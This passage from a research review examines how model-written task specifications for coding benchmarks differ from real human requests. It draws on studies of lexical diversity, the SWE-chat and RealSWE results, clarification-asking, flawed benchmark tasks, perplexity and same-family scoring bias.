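Text length doesn't account for all of the difference in the ratio of different stems to total words. The security collection contains 845 different stems in 7,545 words, while the generated named-system set contains 904 in less than half as many words. Shortening the security text could only remove stems, so the generated set has the more varied vocabulary. But it also covers five unrelated systems, each with its own technical terms, so a high ratio can come from changes of subject as well as from varied wording.

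Text length may also explain why two studies of other kinds of writing seem to disagree, since the shorter texts had the higher diversity ratio in both. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human reviews of research papers averaged 155 words and had a ratio of 0.73, while reviews by 12 models averaged between 194 and 516 words and had ratios of 0.57 to 0.70. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), which compared whole research papers, the model-written papers were shorter than the human ones and had a ratio of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the human papers.

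Model-written text scores higher on measures of lexical diversity that are less sensitive to length. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), models scored 43.0 and human writers 38.5 on a measure that averages diversity within a moving window of fixed size. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), a measure of how long a text runs before its words become repetitive was 32% higher for model-written text, even though each word was easier to predict from the ones before it. Femmer and colleagues didn't use a measure of this kind, so it is unclear whether model-written requirements also score higher.

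### The same ideas from different writers

Repeated ideas may matter more to a benchmark builder than repeated words. If the model writing the tasks often repeats the same requirements, a set of five hundred tasks is less varied than it appears.

In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) repeated a student experiment with language models in place of the people. In the original, each of 30 students interviewed a fictitious customer twice about software for running a summer camp, then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. In the new version, 30 copies of a model played the students and another copy played the customer. They did this with ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and collected 13,958 stories.

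They then compared the writers in pairs and counted the stories in one writer's set that had no match in the other's. Two stories matched if they scored at least 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. On average, 98.6% of a student's stories had no match in another student's set. For the models, the figure ranged from 44.2% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 74.7% for Grok Beta, so on average more than half the stories from one Claude 3 Sonnet run had a match in another run.

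Some of this overlap probably reflects thoroughness, since writers who recover the same core requirements will resemble one another. The customer, whether human or model, answered questions using 53 stories written by experts. Each model's output matched between 58% and 96% of those stories, while the students' matched 53%. The similarity measure may also exaggerate how much the students differed, because it can miss two versions of the same idea. When people checked pairs that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, just too low to count as a match, they judged 5 of 40 to have the same meaning. Even so, missed matches seem unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

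Quattrocchi and colleagues conclude that the models came close to people in style, although the evidence varies by model. They ran 50 stories from each source through GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The average AI probability was 20% for the students' stories, 3% for the experts', 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 80% for Claude 3 Opus's.

### Clearer, but not always

Krishna, Gaur and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications*, asked reviewers directly about ambiguity. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 and CodeLlama-34b. Each model wrote a requirements document for a website where a university manages its student clubs, and software engineering experts wrote a human version. Four reviewers rated every requirement without knowing who had written it.

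The results varied by section. The human document was slightly less ambiguous on what the site should do, and did clearly better on design constraints and connections to other software. The models did well on performance and security. GPT-4's document was three pages long, and the human one was seven. The study compared only one document from each writer, so it is unclear how much of this would recur.

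Quattrocchi and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade the user stories from 1 to 3 for clear language. The experts' stories averaged 2.68 and the students' 2.67. Nine of the ten models scored higher, at 2.71 to 2.93. But the grader also rejected 17% to 77% of the models' stories, depending on the model, as unacceptable on at least one criterion, compared with 9% of the experts' and 15% of the students'. Many of the models' stories did not explain why the user wanted the feature. Claude 3 Opus gave its own stories the lowest rejection rate of any model, which may reflect some bias, although its grades had agreed closely with human ones on a smaller sample. *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at an IT consulting company. Stories by GPT-4o and a Llama model were better formed than the analysts' stories, but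 the analysts' stories had the lowest rejection rate.

Newer models can still write unclear requirements. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini the source code of two programs and guidance on writing good requirements. The study found smells, including ambiguous phrases and sentences that combined several requirements, in 24.5% of the requirements that were supposed to have none. It had no human-written requirements for comparison, and its evaluators often disagreed about what counted as a smell. In an older test, *ReqInOne* (2025), GPT-4o used words such as "appropriate" and "user-friendly", which leave the developer to guess what will satisfy the customer.

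The strongest evidence that model-written requirements are clearer comes from people judging rewrites of their own requirements. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 people each wrote five user stories for a new programming editor, and GPT-4o revised them. The participants typically rated the revisions as more readable, less ambiguous and better at expressing what they had wanted. They knew that an AI had written the revisions, which may have affected their ratings.

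In 43% of cases, participants said the revision included something they considered important but hadn't mentioned. They found factual or logical errors in only 7 of the 130 revisions, although they complained of lost meaning or a change of focus in nine comments. The participants could approve or reject each addition because the requirements were their own. A benchmark builder who has a model rewrite an old bug report usually can't check the additions with the person who filed it.

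### One requirement in two versions

Krishna and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite the weaker requirements in the human document. One of the originals was "Platform should withstand considerable amounts of traffic." The four reviewers gave it an average of 4.75 out of 5 for being understandable but only 1.75 for being unambiguous. GPT-4's version specifies several details that the original leaves open.

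| Human version | GPT-4's version | Decision made for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "should" | "must" | The requirement is an obligation, where "should" could have meant a goal. |
| "traffic" | "concurrent users" | Traffic means people using the site at once, not page views per day or the amount of data sent. |
| "considerable amounts" | "up to 10,000" | The site needs capacity for 10,000 people. A small college might need a few hundred. |
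| "withstand" | "maintain functionality" | The site has to keep working, though it may still be allowed to slow down. |
| (nothing) | "during peak usage times" | The site has to cope with surges as well as ordinary use. |
| (nothing) | "event registration openings and result announcements" | These are examples of the surges to plan for. The researchers' summary of the website mentions event registration but not results. |

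The rewrite is much easier to test, but it is longer (24 words instead of 7) and harder to read (Flesch-Kincaid grade 16.9 instead of 12.4). This is the opposite of the QuRE pattern, because GPT-4 was adding detail to an existing requirement instead of filling a list.

The number 10,000 could be a sensible estimate, but the summary of the website does not give the university's student count. A developer who received only the rewrite could not tell that the figure came from a model and not from the university.

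A rewrite can also overturn an earlier decision. Another requirement in the human-written document set an average response time of 300 milliseconds or less under normal load. CodeLlama's "correction" set a maximum of 500 milliseconds instead.

### Whether readers can tell the difference

A small amount of training can remove the stylistic differences that readers notice. In *ReqBrain*, Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025) fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. They had 166 examples and held back about a fifth of them for evaluation. The examples contained human-written requirements that followed ISO 29148, an international standard that recommends fixed sentence patterns, such as a condition followed by a subject, an action, an object and a constraint.

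Four people with experience in software and requirements engineering then judged whether a person or an AI had written each requirement. They attributed 12 of the original model's 136 requirements to a person (8.8%), compared with 65 of the fine-tuned model's 136 (47.8%). In a separate test that mixed the fine-tuned model's requirements with human-written ones, they were right in 138 of 272 cases (50.7%), about what guessing would achieve.

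The readers also attributed more than half of the real human requirements to an AI. The human examples had been selected for standard sentence patterns, which probably left few personal quirks to recognise. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to imitate formal requirements well enough to pass as human with a small group of readers, but not that it can imitate a hurried message from an accounts office. Even where people see no difference, a solver model might be affected by how predictable the words are.

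## What real requests leave out

The readers who couldn't tell a fine-tuned model's requirements from human ones were looking at formal requirements, only one kind of human-written specification. Engineers at a car maker write requirements for colleagues and suppliers who may have to satisfy them exactly. People who file GitHub issues often write to maintainers they have never met, so they explain what went wrong and how to reproduce it. Someone typing to a coding agent (a model that can search a project, edit its files and run commands) sees the result within minutes and can then add whatever is missing.

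A model-written specification can resemble one of these kinds of text but not the others. Even a convincing imitation of a GitHub issue probably contains much more information than most people give a coding agent.

### What people type to coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large public collection of real sessions with coding agents. The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and agreed to publish their sessions. By September 2026 the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. These developers are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own repository, so the collection may not represent company employees, let alone people who don't program.

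Kim and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of 5,851 sessions to compare real requests with the text in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. They kept only the first request in each session, since a solver in these benchmarks also receives a single message. They also kept only requests to write new code or fix bugs, which excludes the most common specific purpose in SWE-chat, understanding existing code (18% of prompts).

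The filter left 1,589 requests, but users hadn't written all of them. Models had written 542, nearly all of them plans drafted by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and logged as user messages. Other tools had inserted or wrapped another 273. Kim and colleagues removed these and 56 others, leaving 718 requests that people had typed themselves.

About a third of the 1,589 everyday requests were model-written specifications. A detailed model-written plan may be realistic input for a solver whose job is to carry out such plans, but it represents the 718 typed requests poorly.

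GPT-5.4 then sorted the text of the requests and of the benchmark problems into categories of information. The examples in this table are invented.

| Information | Example for the expenses program | Real requests | Benchmark problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | **427** | **845** |
| Problem statement | "monthly totals crash" | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | "leave undated expenses out of the totals" | 5.4% | 73.5% |
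| Reproduction steps | "open March and press Total" | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | "Python 3.12 on Windows" | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | "see the email from 3 March" | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| **Feature requests** | | **291** | **384** |
| Problem statement (the feature wanted) | "add a chart of spending by team" | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motivation | "managers can't see who is over budget" | 8.9% | 96.1% |
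| Additional information | "see the email from 3 March" | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Of the real requests, 88% consisted of a problem statement, either alone or with some additional information, compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. Most of the real requests (87%) were casual in style, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

A long request can still contain little information. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 to 2,776 that Kim and colleagues give for four coding benchmarks. Error messages count as part of the problem statement, so a user who pastes two screens of error output and types "fix" has provided only a problem statement.

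Some of the gap also comes from how people prepare benchmarks. Before sorting the text, Kim and colleagues merged the problem statements in SWE-Bench Pro with the requirements its builders had added. The original GitHub issues would probably be somewhat closer to the typed requests.

### The same tasks with less information

Kim and colleagues built RealSWE to find out how much the missing information matters. It contains 381 task families, each with one coding problem and several versions of its specification.

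The researchers started with 1,229 problems from the two benchmarks. GPT-5.4 assigned each sentence to a category without editing it, then rewrote the sorted text as a casual instruction, leaving code, error messages and file paths unchanged. A family needs text in every category so that researchers can remove one category at a time. Only 302 problems had text in all of them, and the researchers completed another 101 bug reports by adding details of the software environment. They then removed 22 problems that a judge model flagged for serious sorting errors. Of the remaining 381, 192 were bug fixes and 189 were feature requests.

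For the main comparison, 278 families used the problem statement alone and 103 also included the additional information, in line with the proportions in real requests. One of the resulting specifications reads "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Seven solvers attempted each task three times with the original text and three times with the short request.

| Solver | Original text | Short request | Change, bug fixes | Change, feature requests |
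|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average drop of 6.4 percentage points came mostly from bug fixes, where solvers lost 9.1 points, compared with 3.7 on feature requests. Most solvers did slightly more work on the short requests. Their costs rose about 6% on average and their step counts about 2%, so they did little extra investigation to make up for the missing information.

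MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second with the short requests. Kim and colleagues report that these requests shifted the margin between it and Qwen3.7 Plus by 3.7 points in MiMo's favour (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3), but the averages in the table show a shift of only 1.5 points. The larger figure comes from counting a task as solved when at least two of the three runs passed, and it concerns one pair selected from 21. This is reasonable evidence that solvers with similar scores can diverge when the specification changes, but weak evidence about which of these two is better.

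### Which information matters

Kim and colleagues then ran the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models on versions that each left out one category. These are the average resolution rates for bug fixes.

| Specification | Average of four solvers |
|---|---|
| Original text | 56.3% |
| All five categories, in casual style | 56.3% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without environment details | 55.1% |
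| Also without reproduction steps | 54.4% |
| Also without desired behaviour (problem statement only) | 46.4% |

Removing additional information, environment details and reproduction steps together lowered scores by less than 2 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by a further 8 points, with a statistically significant loss for all four solvers. This result doesn't seem to depend on the order of removal, because adding the desired behaviour to four other combinations of information raised the two DeepSeek models' scores by 6.4 to 10.4 points.

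Removing the motivation from feature requests lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a clear drop. A feature request already describes what the user wants, so the solver may have less to guess.

Changing the style while keeping all the information had no statistically significant effect on any of the four solvers, for either kind of task. The average change was zero for bug fixes and a 1.8-point loss for feature requests. The experiment could have missed a modest effect. For example, the 95% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests runs from an 8.8-point loss to a 3.6-point gain.

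The style comparison also provides some evidence about model-written text in general, because GPT-5.4 rewrote largely human-written specifications. Rewording made little difference when the information stayed the same. However, GPT-5.4 was imitating a casual user, so the result may not hold for the polished prose that models write by default.

These results suggest that a tidy specification makes bug fixing easier mainly by stating the desired behaviour. A writer model that is given the finished fix can state what the program should do, and even SWE-smith's prompt, which forbids explaining the cause or the fix, doesn't forbid this. A more casual tone wouldn't remove that information. To match the requests in SWE-chat, a benchmark builder would have to leave the desired behaviour out of about 95% of bug reports. Careful human-written issues also state the desired behaviour, which may be one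 reason SWE-smith's human-written and model-written issues led to similar pass rates.

RealSWE has three important limits:

- **Most of the original text is human.** The 6.4-point drop therefore isn't a gap between model-written and human-written specifications.
- **GPT-5.4 wrote the "realistic" versions.** They keep the precise terms of the original issues, such as the exact names of the option and the command in the example above. Someone in an accounts office might describe the wrong symptom or blame the wrong part of the program, so real requests could be harder than these.
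- **The experiment left out the leading models.** Kim and colleagues name GPT-5.6, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 among the systems they didn't test. A stronger solver might infer more of the missing behaviour, but among the seven they did test, the stronger ones generally lost more points.

### Ambiguous and contradictory descriptions

A specification can be ambiguous or contradictory as well as incomplete. Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, had GPT-4 write three flawed versions of short Python problems from two older benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. One version left out an essential detail, another used wording with several possible meanings, and the third contained conflicting requirements. Five researchers reviewed the flawed versions, judged 85% natural and 93% to have the intended flaw, and corrected the rest.

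Seven solvers attempted the problems, including GPT-4 and models from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 families. Their results are now mainly of historical interest. These are the average shares of problems they solved on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.7% | 45.5% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| MBPP | 42.1% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

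These drops are much larger than those in RealSWE. A solver in RealSWE can look for clues in the surrounding project, whereas a short Python problem has little context beyond its description. The flaws were also deliberate and targeted essential details. Larbi and colleagues add that some solvers may have memorised the original problems, in which case any rewording could lower their scores.

The hidden tests stayed the same throughout, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. One problem originally asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When GPT-4 left out the word "triangular", a solver wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input. That's a sensible way to calculate the volume of a prism, but the tests required the function to calculate the triangle's area itself. When a description contradicts itself, no program can satisfy all of it, and the solver passes only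 if it happens to follow the statements that match the original.

A careful programmer would notice a flaw in a task description and ask about it. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models notice such flaws by showing each one 300 clear and 300 flawed descriptions and asking it to tell them apart. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The best results were 0.47 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP, and some models did slightly worse than guessing.

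### Asking for clarification

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether solvers could recover missing information by asking questions. GPT-4o summarised the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with instructions to convey the general problem but omit the details a coding agent would need to solve it. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **Full:** the solver received the original issue and the developers' comments on it.
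- **Hidden:** the solver received only the summary.
- **Interaction:** the solver received the summary and could question a simulated user up to three times.

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full issue, the comments and a list of the files that needed changing, and was instructed to say it didn't know if it couldn't find the answer in that material.

All six solvers did better when they could ask questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms. When asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the resolution rate it had with the full issue, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to explore the code first and then ask about behaviour it couldn't work out from there, averaging about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and averaged six, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

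In this condition, however, the prompt told the solver that details were missing and that it should ask for them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran a separate test in which each solver received either a full issue or a summary and had to decide whether to ask questions. Given only a neutral instruction to ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 made the right choice 74% of the time but failed to ask questions on 44% of the summaries. When the prompt strongly encouraged questions, the model was right 89% of the time. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions tested, and Llama 3.1 70B asked questions almost equally often whether it had a full issue or a summary.

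These solvers are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may ask more sensibly. The summaries may also have made the test too easy. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with issues in the original SWE-bench that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The human-written issues contained more code, error messages, links and unfinished sentences. It's probably easier to see that a bare summary lacks information than to spot one missing decision in a long and detailed report. So model-written specifications may be unrealistic whether they are vague or tidy.

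Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in the real sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, according to a judge model. These figures suggest that users supply much of the specification after seeing a first attempt, which a benchmark with a single message can't capture. They don't show how often the agent should have asked, because many turns need no clarification and some corrections concern plain mistakes.

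A specification that settles every question doesn't test whether a solver can work out what the user wants. In the expenses example, a good solver would first check how the program handles other incomplete records. It would then decide whether the treatment of undated expenses mattered enough to interrupt the user. If not, it could choose a cautious option, such as listing those expenses separately, and tell the user what it had done. Solvers that are equally good at editing code could differ considerably in this ability.

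### The case for clear specifications

Giving solvers the hurried request might not test this ability, because a sensible choice can still fail the hidden tests and solvers have nobody to ask.

Underspecification was a serious problem in the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people independently checking each one. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It acknowledges that this rule was probably too strict, but it wanted to be confident in the remaining tasks.

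One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test required the function to show a particular warning that the setting was deprecated and would be removed in a later version. Developers had agreed on the wording in a discussion the solver couldn't see. A solver could have made the setting work, as the user might well have wanted, and still failed the test.

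GPT-4o's best resolution rate rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. This supports OpenAI's view that models had failed some of the original tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability.

Even this screening left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. That's about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. In one case the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention. OpenAI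 recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit found similar problems there, including specifications that left out behaviour the hidden tests enforced.

Underspecified tasks can also reward memory, because a solver that saw the answer during training can fill in a missing requirement that nobody could reasonably guess. For one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. RealSWE's tasks also come from public repositories, so its solvers may have recalled some of the missing behaviour. If so, short requests could lower scores more on new tasks.

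The 8-point loss from removing desired behaviour is hard to interpret for the same reason. It reflects a real weakness in tasks where a competent developer could have worked out the behaviour from the rest of the project, but an unfair test in tasks where the behaviour was one of several reasonable choices. RealSWE reports only the combined loss. A benchmark builder could separate the two by asking developers who haven't seen the fix to list every acceptable outcome for the short request, then checking whether the hidden tests accept them all.

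### Benchmarks built around real requests

Some companies have tried to keep requests short while making the grading more flexible. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes CursorBench, which the coding-tool company Cursor builds from its engineers' sessions. Software traces finished code back to the request that led to it, so each task has a real request and a working solution. According to Epoch AI, the tasks include editing, finding bugs, planning, code review and understanding a codebase.

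Jain criticises other benchmarks for rejecting valid alternatives or adding "synthetic requirements to remove underspecification". CursorBench keeps its descriptions short and uses AI agents to grade the work, since several solutions may be acceptable. This should be fairer to a solver that makes a sensible but unexpected choice, although the scores then depend on another model's judgement. It's also unclear whether the descriptions are always the engineers' exact words.

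Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional page for one of its models, describes two CursorBench tasks. One consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program, to test whether the solver checks the claim. A writer model working from the correct solution would be unlikely to make that mistake unless asked to.

Cursor has a commercial interest in CursorBench results because it sells a coding tool and its own models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks but pulled ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. CursorBench may be a better test of what Composer does well, or Cursor may have trained Composer on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the tasks aren't public, as Kim and colleagues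 point out. But the benchmark doesn't always favour Cursor's models. On the version 4.0 leaderboard, which Cursor publishes, models from Anthropic and Google hold the top ten places, with a highest score of 57.8%.

Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, takes a similar approach with its FrontierCode benchmark. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, the task descriptions are "humanlike and deliberately concise" and a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. The solver also receives the project's guidelines on testing and style. This is a realistic way to supply some of the missing information, since a new developer on the project would have the same guidelines.

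Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) addresses fairness and memorisation more than brevity. It contains 113 long programming tasks in five languages, set in active open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are written from scratch and their solutions are never added to the public projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. People write the tests, which check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation. Datacurve has an interest in the benchmark's success too because, as AI Engineer (2026) notes, the company produces training data for coding models and needs a way to show that its data improves them.

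DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, but Kim and colleagues still group it with the benchmarks whose descriptions are longer than real requests. They considered including it in RealSWE, but only 19 of its tasks had all the necessary categories of information, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those 19 even with the original text. DeepSWE therefore provides no evidence yet about how much worse solvers would do if its specifications were as sparse as the requests in SWE-chat.

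## Predictable text and the models that read it

Model-written text can differ from human writing in ways that people don't notice but a language model can measure. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted the tokens that actually came. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, give the standard formula, which for a text of n tokens is

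perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after seeing all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities together, taking the nth root and inverting the result gives the same number.

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. If the probabilities for a second text are 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.02, the product is 1/4,000 and the perplexity is about 8.0. One surprising token can make a large difference. Changing only the last probability in the first text to 0.02 would raise its perplexity from 2.8 to 5.3.

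Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, and it doesn't measure clarity, since a vague sentence can be easy to predict.

### Why model-written text is predictable

A model writes by sampling from its own probabilities, so it picks a token with probability 0.02 only about once in fifty times, whereas a person uses an unlikely word whenever it fits their meaning. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes the result as truncated "tails", meaning that models produce fewer rare or extreme outputs than people do.

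Text from one model also tends to be predictable to others. On average, the logarithm of perplexity is the sum of two quantities:

log perplexity = (variability of the writer) + (mismatch between writer and reader)

The mismatch is zero when a model reads text that it sampled in the same context. It is probably small between models trained on similar data. Even when there is some mismatch, a writer whose text varies little can be easy to predict.

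Measurements with unrelated models support this. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to score personal stories before and after newer models rewrote them. The average perplexity was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Huang and colleagues found that model-written versions of human-written passages had lower perplexity than the originals under both a Llama model and a Qwen model.

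A specification written from a finished fix may be a partial exception, because the model writing it has access to the fix and the solver doesn't. In the expenses example, the key `undated` is easy to predict from the repaired code, but a solver without that code would give it a low probability. So a tidy specification won't always have lower perplexity than a hurried one.

### Separating three explanations

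If solvers do better on model-written text, its regularity could be responsible in several ways. Each explanation makes a different prediction.

| Explanation | Who benefits | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Easier wording | All solvers | Scores rise when a model rewrites the text without changing its content |
| Same-family advantage | Solvers related to the writer model | These solvers gain more from the text than other solvers do |
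| Shortcuts | Any solver that picks up a telltale pattern | Scores stay high after researchers remove information needed to do the task properly |

Comparing a solver's scores on different writers' text isn't enough to show a same-family advantage. Suppose a solver passes 80% of the tasks its own family wrote and 70% of the rest. If unrelated solvers score 75% and 65%, everyone gains 10 points and the family's tasks are simply easier:

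(80 − 75) − (70 − 65) = 0

If the unrelated solvers score 65% on both sets, the advantage is (80 − 65) − (70 − 65) = 10 points.

Researchers can test for shortcuts by hiding part of each item. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) does this for a task in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. The researchers trained classifiers on only the second sentence, so any accuracy above guessing had to come from patterns in its wording. Human-written versions of this task also contain such patterns, so a comparison needs both human-written and model-written text.

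### Whether easier wording raises accuracy

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found that prompts with lower perplexity generally gave better results across a wide range of tasks. They expanded a small set of human-written prompts by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into another language and back. The result is a correlation from an earlier generation of models, and prompts with unusual phrasing may do worse partly because they are also confusing. *FamiCom* (2024) added a measure of complexity, since a familiar prompt can still describe a hard task.

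If predictable wording helped much, automatic paraphrasing should tend to raise scores. Later studies mostly found small changes or losses. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. *Say It Another Way* (2025) tested nine small models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Gemma 3 12B fell from 56.7% to 55.5% or 54.3%, depending on the paraphrasing method, while Gemma 3 4B rose from 32.3% to about 33%. Several of the other models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

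These studies don't rule out a small benefit from more predictable wording. A paraphrase can lose a detail, and models may have memorised the original questions, either of which could hide the benefit.

RealSWE's casual rewrites barely changed scores, which also suggests that wording matters little in coding tasks when the content stays the same. But the experiment may not have tested predictability, since a casual style isn't necessarily more predictable. It also couldn't have detected an advantage for the writer model's own family, because GPT-5.4 wrote the rewrites and none of the solvers were OpenAI models.

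### Same-family advantage

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) made an early attempt to measure this advantage in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. Six models each generated test data for three language tasks, such as identifying what a customer wants, and were then tested on all the data. The researchers defined a model's "bias factor" as how far it scored above the six-model average on its own data, minus the corresponding figure for the other models' data.

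The abstract concludes that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones don't. The results support this poorly:

- GPT-4o had a higher average bias factor than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 0.033 and 0.019.
- The paper gives Llama-3-70B an average of −0.095, but this is the sum of its six results. The average is −0.016, which is higher than the smaller Llama model's.
- The smaller Mixtral model did have a higher average than the larger one, at 0.061 and 0.016. Without one dataset of tweets, however, the averages are 0.030 and 0.022.

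Each test used only 200 examples, so many of these differences could be noise. The study is now mainly useful for its method.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) went further by separating wording from other causes. Seven models wrote questions and answers for tests of mathematics and language understanding. The researchers divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a reference group, then did the same for a human-written test. On average, the ratio was higher on the models' own tests by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Further experiments isolated three possible causes of the difference.

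| Cause | Experiment | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The model paraphrases human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | o3-mini, standing in for people, paraphrases and answers the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | The model supplies the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

If the reference group scored 60% on average, the wording effect would be about 1.2 percentage points in mathematics and 0.4 in language understanding. Errors in the answer key mattered much more. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key is likely to make the same mistake when tested, and then receives credit for it. Benchmarks with hidden tests largely avoid this problem if people wrote the tests, but may not if the writer model also produced them.

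Wording can matter more in languages that models write badly. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data. Each model then translated all the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the models also judged the translations, the difference grew to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

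Part of the cause was repetitive text. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than competing models did. Xu and colleagues say that such model-specific patterns are minimal in languages with plenty of training data. The advantage is therefore probably smaller for specifications in English.

#### Results for newer models

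Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 report how models did on items generated by models in their own family, but many of the comparisons don't adjust for difficulty. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.95 and 0.88 on a retrieval measure when other GPT models had generated the data, and 0.56 when Claude Sonnet 4 had. GPT-5 was the only solver in the comparison, so the gap may reflect harder data from Claude rather than a same-family advantage.

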